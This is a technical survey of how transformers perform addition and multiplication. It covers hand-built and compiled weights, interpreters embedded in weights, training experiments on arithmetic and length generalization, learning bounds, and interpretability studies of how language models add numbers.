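1. At each digit of the second number, attention fetches the digit in the same place of the first number. Adding the two gives the digit sum s, between 0 and 18.
2. The feed-forward part computes two flags from s, using only ReLU(s − 8), ReLU(s − 9) and ReLU(s − 10). One flag is 1 unless s is 9, and the other is 1 if s is at least 10.
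3. At the position that is about to write a digit of the answer, one attention head fetches s for that place. Another searches the lower places, with a score that falls by 4 for every place of distance and a large penalty for sums of 9.
4. The feed-forward part adds the carry to s and subtracts 10 if the result is 10 or more.

If every lower sum is 9, as in 2,748 + 6,251, the search has no digit place to stop at. The equals sign comes right after the units digit, so it can act as an extra place with a sum of 0, where the search stops. The plus sign can also act as a place with a sum of 0, above the top digit, where the answer may have an extra digit.

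Softmax never puts all its weight on one place, but with steps of 4, all places beyond the nearest suitable one together get less than 2% of the weight. The head therefore returns a number below 0.02 or above 0.98, which a ReLU step turns into exactly 0 or 1. For the output, the network can give digit d the logit 2dt − d², where t is the digit it has computed. This equals t² − (t − d)², so the right digit's logit is 1 higher than the next highest. Every product in 2dt − d² is a whole number no larger than 162, which bfloat16 stores exactly.

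Only the position codes in this network depend on the length of the numbers. If each place has its own entry in the position vectors, the matrices can hold any table of scores, and the method is exact at any length as long as each place has a distinct code. The powers-of-ten method computes the same function on the same hardware but fails in bfloat16 at the fourth digit, so the precision needed for addition depends on the algorithm.

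The order in which the model writes the digits also matters. If it starts from the units, it can work out each carry from the previous place, without a search. There was a carry exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of the two input digits in that place. For 8 + 3, the model writes 1, which is smaller than 11, so there was a carry.

### The smallest transformer that adds

In 2026 the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The results became the starting point of AdderBoard, a public contest with one list for trained weights and one for weights set by hand. The table shows the standings as of April 2026.

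| Entry | Weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first attempt | trained | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex, first attempt | trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained entry | trained | 62 | 100% |
| TinyAdder | set by hand | 36 | 100% |
| Smallest entry set by hand | set by hand | 10 | 100% |

To prevent obvious cheating, the rules require a network to contain attention, write the answer one digit at a time, and run with decoding code that would work for any other transformer. But only distinct parameters count toward the total, and fixed position codes are excluded. The 10-parameter entry uses vectors of two numbers and reuses its parameters in many places, and much of the procedure for addition is built into its architecture. By its creator's count, TinyAdder would have 95 parameters if every nonzero number in its full matrices counted.

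*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes TinyAdder as a member of the powers-of-ten family. Its attention weights shrink tenfold per position to give each digit its place value, and the network adds both numbers into a single running total. To write each digit of the answer, it subtracts the digits it has already written from the total and picks the digit that fits what remains. The total can reach almost 20 billion, where float32 numbers are 2,048 apart. Float32 would lose the last three digits of the answer, so TinyAdder uses float64.

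The contest tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs and ten special cases, including the longest chains of carries. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, so a score of 100% covers only a tiny sample, and the special cases matter more than the random ones. When the weights were set by hand, the algorithm is known and can be used to argue that the entry is correct on the untested pairs. For a trained entry, someone first has to work out what algorithm it uses.

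### Weights written by AI agents

Writing weights by hand used to take an expert days. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do it. An agent wrote code that set every weight of a small transformer, saw the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples, and revised the code about 39 times on average. The rules banned any training, and the team audited the runs for violations.

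The tasks included adding and multiplying five-digit numbers, sorting digits, and finding the greatest common divisor of two three-digit numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on 13 such tasks twice each, and all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. It spent most of its revisions making the networks smaller, and the smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. Two smaller Claude models mostly solved the same tasks, with medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters. The agents mostly translated textbook algorithms instead of inventing new ones. A new session could rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words, also with 100% accuracy.

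The multiplication network also has the precision problem. At each digit of the second number, the first layer multiplies that digit by the whole first number. For 34 × 12, the products are 34 and 68. The second layer adds them with their place values, 340 + 68 = 408, and subtracts what the model has already written to find the next digit. For five-digit factors, the total can reach 9,999,800,001. The network needs float64 and breaks in float32, which can only represent numbers 1,024 apart at that size. A network that worked column by column, as people do on paper, would never need a number above 450, because a column holds at most five products of two digits plus a carry.

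Mehta and colleagues caution that perfect scores on their tests don't guarantee a right answer for every input, though some tasks have few enough inputs to test them all. According to the notes in its code, the best network for finding the greatest common divisor makes no errors on the million pairs of three-digit numbers.

### From programs to weights

A compiler, rather than a person, can set the weights. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. The "select" operation compares every pair of positions and keeps the pairs that meet a condition, as attention scores do. The "aggregate" operation averages the values at the selected positions, and other operations work on each position separately, as the feed-forward layers do.

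In RASP, a condition on one pair of positions can't express "nearest", so finding the nearest lower place whose digit sum isn't 9 takes an extra step. The program can first count, for each place, how many lower places have a sum other than 9. The nearest one is then the place whose own sum isn't 9 and whose count is one lower. If the digit sums from the units up are 11, 9, 9 and 8, the counts are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The thousands place has count 1, so it selects the only place with count 0, the units, whose sum of 11 produces a carry.

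Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. They built it to test interpretability methods, which try to work out what happens inside networks. Because the researchers know which program the weights implement, they can check whether a method recovers it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects scattered techniques for setting weights by hand into recipes, from doing arithmetic in feed-forward layers to moving data between positions with attention.

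Converting a transformer back into a program is harder. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows that a program in a variant of RASP can reproduce a given transformer, but that program is exponentially larger than the transformer. A second step therefore simplifies it, and only experiments can show whether the simplified program still behaves the same way.

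### Interpreters built into weights

A compiled network runs one program. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), for instance, gives every line of a program its own group of attention heads, so a longer program needs a larger network. If the weights instead encode an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, the program to be run can go into the prompt, and a longer one doesn't need a larger network. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) described such a design, in which the input holds instructions and memory, and a fixed number of layers runs over it repeatedly.

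*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a much faster network, which Tzamos built with others at the company Percepta. It has seven layers and vectors of 36 entries, and its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that compilers can translate C programs into. To calculate 3 + 5, the model writes one line for storing 3, one for storing 5, one for the sum 8, and one for the output. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

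The model cannot change tokens it has already written, so reading memory means finding the right earlier entry. Attention does this with two numbers per key. The entry for address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a query for address i is (i, 1). (The post leaves out the minus sign.) The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest at j = i and lower by 1 at the neighbouring addresses. For i = 7, the scores of addresses 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48.

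This trick has a precision limit too. If the computer rounds each product to float32, the lookup is exact up to address 4,096. At 4,097, the correct entry and the entry at address 4,096 both score 16,785,408. In float64, this doesn't happen until near address 95 million.

Keys with two entries also make the model fast. Each key is a point in the plane, and the key with the highest score is always on the outer edge of the points. A program that keeps the points on this edge sorted can find the highest-scoring key among a million in about 20 comparisons, while ordinary attention would compute a million scores. The model generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It solved one of the hardest known Sudokus in under three minutes, enough time to generate millions of tokens at that speed.

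Percepta's model got every Sudoku in its benchmarks right. Unlike Brösamle and Eckstein's transformer, which learned its search from examples, it runs an ordinary Sudoku solver step by step. Tzamos points out that if the solver is correct, so is its execution. This holds as long as no lookup exceeds the precision of the format. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild whose output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token. The speed of Percepta's model depends on two-dimensional keys and on attention that picks a single best entry, so existing language models can't simply adopt its method.

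### A processor inside a language model

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, October 2026) built a computer into an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Agrawal compiled a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a standard open design, into 11 extra layers placed before Qwen's own. The processor's memory is the running state that some of the layers keep from token to token. The processor runs programs in C and MicroPython and passes the official RISC-V test suite, according to OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026). Qwen requests calculations in the format it learned for calling tools, and the added layers write the reply.

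A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), reports accuracy on several sets of 40 arithmetic questions. The combined model got 97.5% to 100% right, and plain Qwen with an external Python tool got 95% to 100%. The two are about equal, since one question out of 40 is 2.5 points. According to the post, Qwenputer does the arithmetic inside its weights but needs a driver program to load the processor's software and hide its working tokens from Qwen's layers.

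Interpreting a program is slow when the program is a neural network. In a follow-up, QwenPU, Agrawal's processor ran a small story-writing model, using about 53,000 host tokens for each of the model's tokens. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) instead compiled a story writer directly into Qwen3.5-0.8B, and it needs one host token per character.

The small network is designed around bfloat16, which holds every whole number from −256 to 256. Each hidden unit tests whether a sum reaches a threshold, using the same pair of ReLUs as the carry layer. If the largest and smallest possible sums are at most 511 apart, either this pair or its mirror image stays between −256 and 256. The first layer adds 24 weights between −7 and 7, so its largest and smallest possible sums are 336 apart, and the later layers add at most 500 weights of −1 or 1. In test runs of 300 characters, the compiled network exactly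 matched a separate whole-number version. These restrictions and the 16-character window may have reduced the network's quality. It needs 1.145 bits per character to encode new stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs.

### Whether training would find such weights

TinyAdder's creator doubts that training could feasibly find that network, because its enormous logits would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains in float64. In the contest, the smallest trained network has about six times as many parameters as the smallest hand-set one. Part of that gap may only reflect how much effort people have put into each kind of network, and the trained record fell from 6,080 parameters to 62 within months.

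Training sometimes produces something similar. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, trained a small adder whose first block gives neighbouring places weights in a ratio of roughly 1 : 10 : 100, as in the powers-of-ten method. But Liu acknowledges that the architecture may be fitted to digit addition, so the result is weak evidence about general models.

A construction also doesn't show what a general language model contains. Agrawal had to add a processor to Qwen because nobody can assume that Qwen already has one, and the 62-parameter adder can only add. A large model trained on ordinary text may have learned the powers-of-ten method, the search for a place that isn't a nine, a mixture of the two or something else, and finding out requires inspecting its weights and activity.

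## Experiments that train networks on arithmetic

Researchers train transformers on sums and products to see whether training finds weights as good as those of the hand-built networks. They vary the number format, how the digits appear in the text, the written steps in the training data, or the length of the numbers.

### Number formats

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, studied adding two numbers, adding a list of numbers, and multiplying two numbers. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per value can add two n-digit numbers if its vectors have about n² entries. For the other two tasks, the number of entries would have to grow faster than any power of the input length.

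The reason is that both tasks involve counting. To find out whether most of nine digits, each 0 or 1, are 1s, we can add them up and then add 5. If at least five of them are 1s, the total is between 10 and 14, so its first digit is 1. Otherwise the total is between 5 and 9. We can also count by multiplying. To count the 1s in the list 1, 0, 1, we can write it as 10001 and multiply by 10101. The product is 101020101, or 1 01 02 01 01 in groups of two digits, and the middle group is the count. Fixed-precision transformers of polynomial size stay within AC0, and AC0 circuits cannot compute majorities.

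With logarithmic precision, a transformer of fixed size can add lists of any length, and vectors of about n² entries are enough for multiplication, a problem in TC0. Feng and colleagues count int4, int8 and 8-bit floats as fixed precision and float32 as logarithmic. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular format fails, so they also trained three-layer and five-layer networks in float32 and bfloat16, on 51.2 million examples each.

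| Task | Digits per number | float32 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | up to 32 | above 94% | above 94% |
| Adding three binary numbers | 2 to 11 | nearly perfect | steep fall between 7 and 10 digits |
| Adding three decimal numbers | 1 to 4 | above 90% | few right answers |
| Multiplying binary numbers | 2 to 14 | better than bfloat16 | sharp drop at 13 digits |
| Multiplying decimal numbers | 2 to 5 | better than bfloat16 | marked drop at 3 digits (three layers) or 4 digits (five layers) |

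(For three decimal numbers, the paper's set-up lists up to four digits, but its discussion of the results mentions lengths up to ten.)

The theorem doesn't explain the gap for sums of three numbers, because its hard case is adding a long list. AC0 circuits can add three numbers by working column by column to replace them with two numbers that have the same total, then adding those two. Training is another possible cause. If the software keeps the weights in bfloat16 during training, a change of 0.001 to a weight of 1 is lost to rounding, so the network may never reach good weights even if bfloat16 can represent them. Training in float32 and then running the network in bfloat16 would separate the effect of rounding during training from its effect when the network runs.

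Feng and colleagues similarly compared the bfloat16 version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with a 4-bit version of the same weights. On sums of three numbers, the 4-bit version's accuracy was up to nearly 20% lower. Fine-tuning it on 60,000 examples didn't always bring it up to the original model's accuracy. But their quantization method, AWQ, compresses only the weights. The sums inside the model keep their higher precision, whereas the theorem concerns networks in which those sums have few bits too.

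### Multiplying without written steps

In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get over 90% of three-digit products right without written steps, although five-digit products are still too hard for the best ones.

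Small models trained only on questions and answers also did badly. As a first remedy, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained one model to write out the steps, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's internal states without writing the steps (*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). Their simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) teaches a model to write out every step, then gradually removes tokens from the start of the steps in the training data until only the question and answer remain. With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers directly with up to 99% accuracy. GPT-4, with worked examples in its prompt and the steps written out, got 77% of four-digit products and 44% of five-digit products right.

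Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared the two training methods on a transformer with two layers and four attention heads, using 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Training that gradually removed the intermediate steps produced 100% accuracy on new products. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the same network reached about 1%, and a 12-layer network did no better.

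### Why the middle digits are hard

The networks in this experiment write the product from the units up. For 47 × 86, a correct method has to go through these totals:

1. Units: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2, carry 4.
2. Tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84. Write 4, carry 8.
3. Hundreds: 4 × 8 + 8 = 40. Write 0, carry 4.
4. Thousands: write 4.

Multiplying 47 by 86 column by column, with carries, gives totals of 42, 84 and 40 and a product of 4,042. The totals contain everything the later digits need from earlier columns, but the training data shows only the last digit of each total. With four-digit factors, the units digit of the product depends on one product of two digits, the thousands digit on ten, and the millions digit on all 16.

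In the failed runs, the error fell almost at once on the two lowest digits and the top digit, then on the hundreds digit. The network never learned the four digits in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but a product counts as correct only if all eight are right. The top digit is easy even though it depends on every input digit. In 8,331 × 5,015, the leading digits put the product near 41.5 million, and during training the network is already given the correct millions digit, 1, so the top digit must be 4.

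Bai and colleagues describe the failure as a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the error although much better weights exist elsewhere. To test this explanation, they added an affine map that predicted the total at each digit from the output of two attention heads in the second layer, and they penalized the squared error of that prediction during training. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. This remedy requires the researcher to know the algorithm, so it doesn't help with tasks whose intermediate results nobody knows.

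### Changing the text instead

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers and changed only how the numbers were written, by putting a space between neighbouring digits. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that without spaces, the vector at each position must both represent the digit just written and prepare the next one, while a space leaves a position free for preparing. But the spaces also give the network more passes before each digit and change the distances between digits, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A single failed run also doesn't show how often the format without spaces fails. These networks wrote the top digit first, but they too learned the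 middle digits last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern when transformers multiplied a 50-digit number by a one-digit number: they learned the answer from both ends at once.

The table compares the accuracy of direct answers, without written steps at test time.

| Work | Network | Digits | Ordinary training | Changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 4 × 4 | 29% | 97% |
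| *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* | GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | 5 × 5 | 2% | 96% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 layers | 4 × 4 | about 1% | 100% (steps removed), 99% (extra signal) |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 layers | 4 × 4 | 1% | 89% (spaces, best of three runs) |

Written steps don't help if one of them is still too hard for the network. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with about 10.6 million parameters that splits 983 × 43 into parts such as 900 × 40. The network got the parts right but had to add them all in one step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. It scored 0% on multi-digit products, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The paper concludes that six layers can't represent a nine-term sum, but the experiment shows only that the network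 didn't learn to compute one with this training. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network combines up to 16 products of digits, so a lack of layers is an unlikely explanation.

### Networks that could but didn't

A shallow transformer can compute parity in one pass, but it may not learn to do so from training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits. Most training examples contained only the question and the answer, and a quarter also included the running parity after each bit. After about ten million examples, the networks' accuracy under greedy decoding was still no better than guessing. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to too few examples rather than too few layers or parameters.

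By then the networks had learned the written method, but greedy decoding didn't use it. A long answer always starts with the first bit of the question. A short answer is just the parity, which the network can only guess, so half of the short answers start with that bit too. Let p be the share of long answers in the training data. After writing the first bit, the network gives a weight of p to continuing and (1 − p)/2 to stopping. Greedy decoding therefore continues only if p is greater than ⅓, and the experiments showed a threshold close to this value.

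Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, moved the networks past the threshold. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so keeping only the correct answers drops half the short ones and raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after very few further examples. Networks that had seen long multiplication written out in a quarter of their examples also went from about 0% to 100% on five-digit products. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the examples, the networks hadn't learned the written method after 38 hours on a graphics chip, so there were no correct long answers to reward.

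The AdderBoard contest shows how misleading failed runs can be. Papailiopoulos notes that several participants saw accuracy collapse in trained adders with fewer than about 800 parameters. The smallest trained entry has since come down to 62, and Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, reached 100% on the contest's test with 57. (An AI agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) has designed an adder with only five.)

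Zarechnev's main improvement was to begin training with many long carries and reduce their share on a fixed schedule. In random pairs of ten-digit numbers, a carry runs from the units through every other place only about once in two billion pairs, so a network hardly ever trains on one. With the new schedule, all three runs of a 74-parameter network succeeded, while the earlier recipe had succeeded in about one run in ten on a network of 75 parameters. Accuracy on whole sums typically stayed near zero for 20,000 to 40,000 training steps and then rose above 90% within a few thousand more, so stopping at 15,000 steps would have wrongly suggested that the network was too small.

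Small transformers learn addition reliably when they have enough capacity and well-chosen training data. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports on 46 small models trained on data with extra hard cases. Of these models, 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on additions and subtractions of up to 13 digits.

### Numbers longer than those in training

A network that has learned to add 20-digit numbers may fail at 25 digits. One cause is that its position vectors mark a digit's place in the whole text, not in the number. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues added a vector that marks each digit's place within its own number. Transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits then added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Hanseul Cho and colleagues gave digits with the same place value the same position label, and extended addition from 30 digits in training to 200.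 Both methods supply the alignment of the digits, so the network has less of the algorithm to learn. For multiplication, Wei (2026) puts the gains from this line of work at two to three times the trained length in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, asked which tasks extend to longer inputs. They analysed gradient descent on a one-layer transformer without position vectors that applies a list of moves to a starting state and writes the new state after each move. The answer depends on how moves and states are related:

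- **A clock hand.** Exactly one move takes the hand from one given hour to another. Training on short lists is enough for much longer ones. The last digit of a running sum works like a clock with ten positions.
- **Five cups.** Of the 120 ways to rearrange the cups, 24 take the ball from place 1 to place 3. Attention then spreads over irrelevant parts of the text, and the method extends only to a fixed multiple of the trained length.

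For the second kind of task, the network can repeatedly solve lists somewhat longer than those it trained on and then train on its own solutions. Huang and colleagues proved that each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum in their setting. Experiments with a six-position clock and with rearrangements of five items agreed with the theory. The proof covers only one simple architecture and tasks with written steps, so it doesn't show how far a large model's arithmetic extends.

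*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, two fixed-precision transformers that give the same answers on every text up to some length C also give the same answers on all longer texts. These transformers behave like machines that never return to a state they have left. Suppose two of them disagree on some long text, and treat the pair as one combined machine. Each token either moves the combined machine to a new state or leaves its state unchanged. Deleting the tokens that change nothing gives a shorter text that leads to the same disagreement. This text is no longer than the number of times the state can change, so two transformers that disagree on any text must also disagree on one within that length.

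This guarantee requires agreement on every text up to length C, not just a random sample. Ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign can form almost nine trillion texts of length 12, so experiments that test a few thousand sums up to some length fall far short of this. Training on a larger scale may not help either. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points to growing evidence that the size of the model and the number of examples often don't determine whether it generalizes to longer texts.

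### How many examples training needs

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) gives a general bound on the number of examples that guarantees learning. That number grows in proportion to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a family of networks can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For transformers with W weights, L attention and feed-forward layers, and inputs of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most about L × W × log(WT).

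For a network like that of Satariyan and colleagues, with about 4.8 million weights and 12 such layers, the formula gives roughly a billion examples, leaving out a constant factor. They used a million. The bound covers the hardest functions such a network can represent, and multiplication is much more regular than those. The bound also assumes a learner that finds weights fitting all the training examples. In the failed runs of Bai and colleagues, the network got only about 1% of its training examples right, so a lack of examples was not the immediate problem.

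If the training data contains the written steps, their number affects the bound only through the logarithm. But the order of the steps matters. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers to find the parity of k chosen bits out of 100. The number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on k when every example went through the bits in the same order, but it grew almost in proportion to k when each example used a random order.

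The format of the answer also affects how many examples a network needs. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), by Nayoung Lee and colleagues, compared two ways of writing three-digit sums. Networks that wrote the top digit first levelled off slightly above 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 examples. Networks that wrote the units first, and so didn't have to search for carries, went abruptly from failing to adding perfectly as the number of examples grew.

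With three-digit numbers, researchers can test every input. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) lists all one million pairs, trains on a small share and tests on the rest. When the training share for addition was as low as 0.4%, or 4,000 pairs, the standard methods failed to generalize and a modified transformer did better. A perfect score on such a test would cover every pair left out of training, but only for three-digit numbers.

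*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn any program in a variant of RASP, the language for writing transformer algorithms. The bound applies to a learner that repeatedly draws random weights until they fit every example. No one could train a large model this way, but the bound doesn't depend on whether gradient descent gets stuck.

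### Training that provably gives exact arithmetic

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that gradient descent can learn binary addition and multiplication with no errors on any input of a fixed length. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible pairs.

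The training examples are rules, not sums. For instance, where both numbers have a 1, one rule outputs a 0 in that place and a carry. In each round, the network applies all matching rules at once, and the software rounds the result to 0s and 1s, which the network takes as its next input. Adding ten-bit numbers takes at most 20 rounds. Multiplying them takes up to 430 rounds, and training for it takes 210 examples.

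The proof requires several further conditions:

- The network has two layers and is infinitely wide, which makes its behaviour after training predictable by a formula.
- The encoding of the inputs keeps the rules from overlapping, so that learning one doesn't disturb another.
- A single trained network may be wrong. The guarantee applies, with high probability, to the average of many separately trained networks, and their number grows with the square of the number of bits.
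- Longer numbers need a larger input and new training.

The result shows that gradient descent has no general difficulty learning exact rules. It is weak evidence about language models that see only finished sums, because the training data here contains the algorithm, one rule at a time. Back de Luca and colleagues leave open whether a network can learn exactly when it must work out the rules from partial examples.

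Wei trained a much smaller network in a similar way and tested it on much longer numbers. The network is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates itself from its immediate neighbours. The grid starts with the products of all pairs of binary digits. At each step these products move diagonally towards the first column, where the carries travel downwards. The network has 321 parameters and learned the update rule from random intermediate states of products of 2- to 6-bit numbers. It was right on every product Wei tried, up to 4,096 bits, which took 4,106 steps.

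Transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single update perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat it. Wei explains that softmax spreads attention differently when the number of cells changes. In the automaton, each update uses the same small neighbourhood whatever the grid size, and rounding to whole numbers after every step removes small errors before they add up.

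At each length above 16 bits, Wei tested only 50 random pairs, so the tests alone don't prove that the network is right for every pair. But the network can be checked completely, because under the correct rule no cell ever holds a number above 3, which leaves only several thousand different neighbourhoods. If the network updates each of them correctly, it multiplies correctly at every length, as long as the grid fits in memory. A transformer can't be checked this way, because each position can depend on the whole text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

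## What is found inside models that add and multiply

Researchers can't tell from a trained transformer's score on test sums which method it uses, so they have to look inside the model. The method determines which untested sums the model will get wrong.

### How researchers look inside

A probe is a small affine map that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the last digit of the sum, from the vector at one position. If it succeeds, the vector contains that information, but later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers can remove part of the model's activity, for instance by replacing it with its average over many prompts, or copy in activity from another prompt, which is called patching. Suppose a model answers 86 to 64 + 22. If copying one vector from its run on 51 + 22 changes the answer to 73, later layers were getting the first number from that vector.

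Researchers can also pass an intermediate result straight to the final affine map. The logits then show which answers that layer favours.

### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, to add two numbers, each up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right. Every number up to 520 is a single token for this model, so it outputs the whole answer in one step.

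For 15 + 93, one layer raised the logits of all even numbers, another raised the numbers that end in 8, and most layers raised the numbers near 108. Each of these patterns is roughly a wave along the number line. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with much longer ones. A wave of period 520 that is 1 at 108 is still 0.99993 at 107, so it barely separates neighbours, while a wave of period 2 falls from 1 to −1 between the same two numbers. The long wave only needs to be higher at 108 than at 98 and 118, so its peak can be a few units off.

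Zhou and colleagues then removed the long or the short waves from different parts of the model and measured its accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention | From the feed-forward parts | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (period above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the feed-forward parts, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, the errors were smaller than 6.

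The waves come from ordinary training on text. GPT-2 Small, trained on these sums from random weights, reached only 54% accuracy. With number vectors taken from a pre-trained model and held fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models without fine-tuning them. When adding numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the vector for a number *a* with nine functions: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of *a* for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sine and cosine for each period trace a circle, which combines with the straight line from *a* itself to make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The height represents the size of the number, and the position around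 the circle represents its remainder when divided by the period.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of all numbers that end in 5. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

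To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real vector. At the best layer, the real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the vectors vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the helices of both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into logits.

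Computing the rotation by formula requires cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, which multiplies the cosine and sine for one number by those for the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in the model.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined single neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The prompts covered all four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B. For 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest.

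About 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough for the model to calculate correctly. Nikankin and colleagues could name a pattern that fitted 91% of these 3,200 neurons per operation. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums that the type should help with, and by less on other sums. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table. Sums that the model got wrong did not lack matching neurons, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

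### The two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of millions of units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable pattern. The researchers then followed the strongest connections between features.

A model adding 36 and 59 uses two paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92". On the other, features for the last digits 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

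We can imitate the combination by taking the number closest to the estimate that has the required last digit:

| Estimate | Last digit | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 5 | 95 | none |
| 89 | 5 | 85 | 10 too low |
| 101 | 5 | 105 | 10 too high |
| 92 | 4 | 94 | 1 too low |

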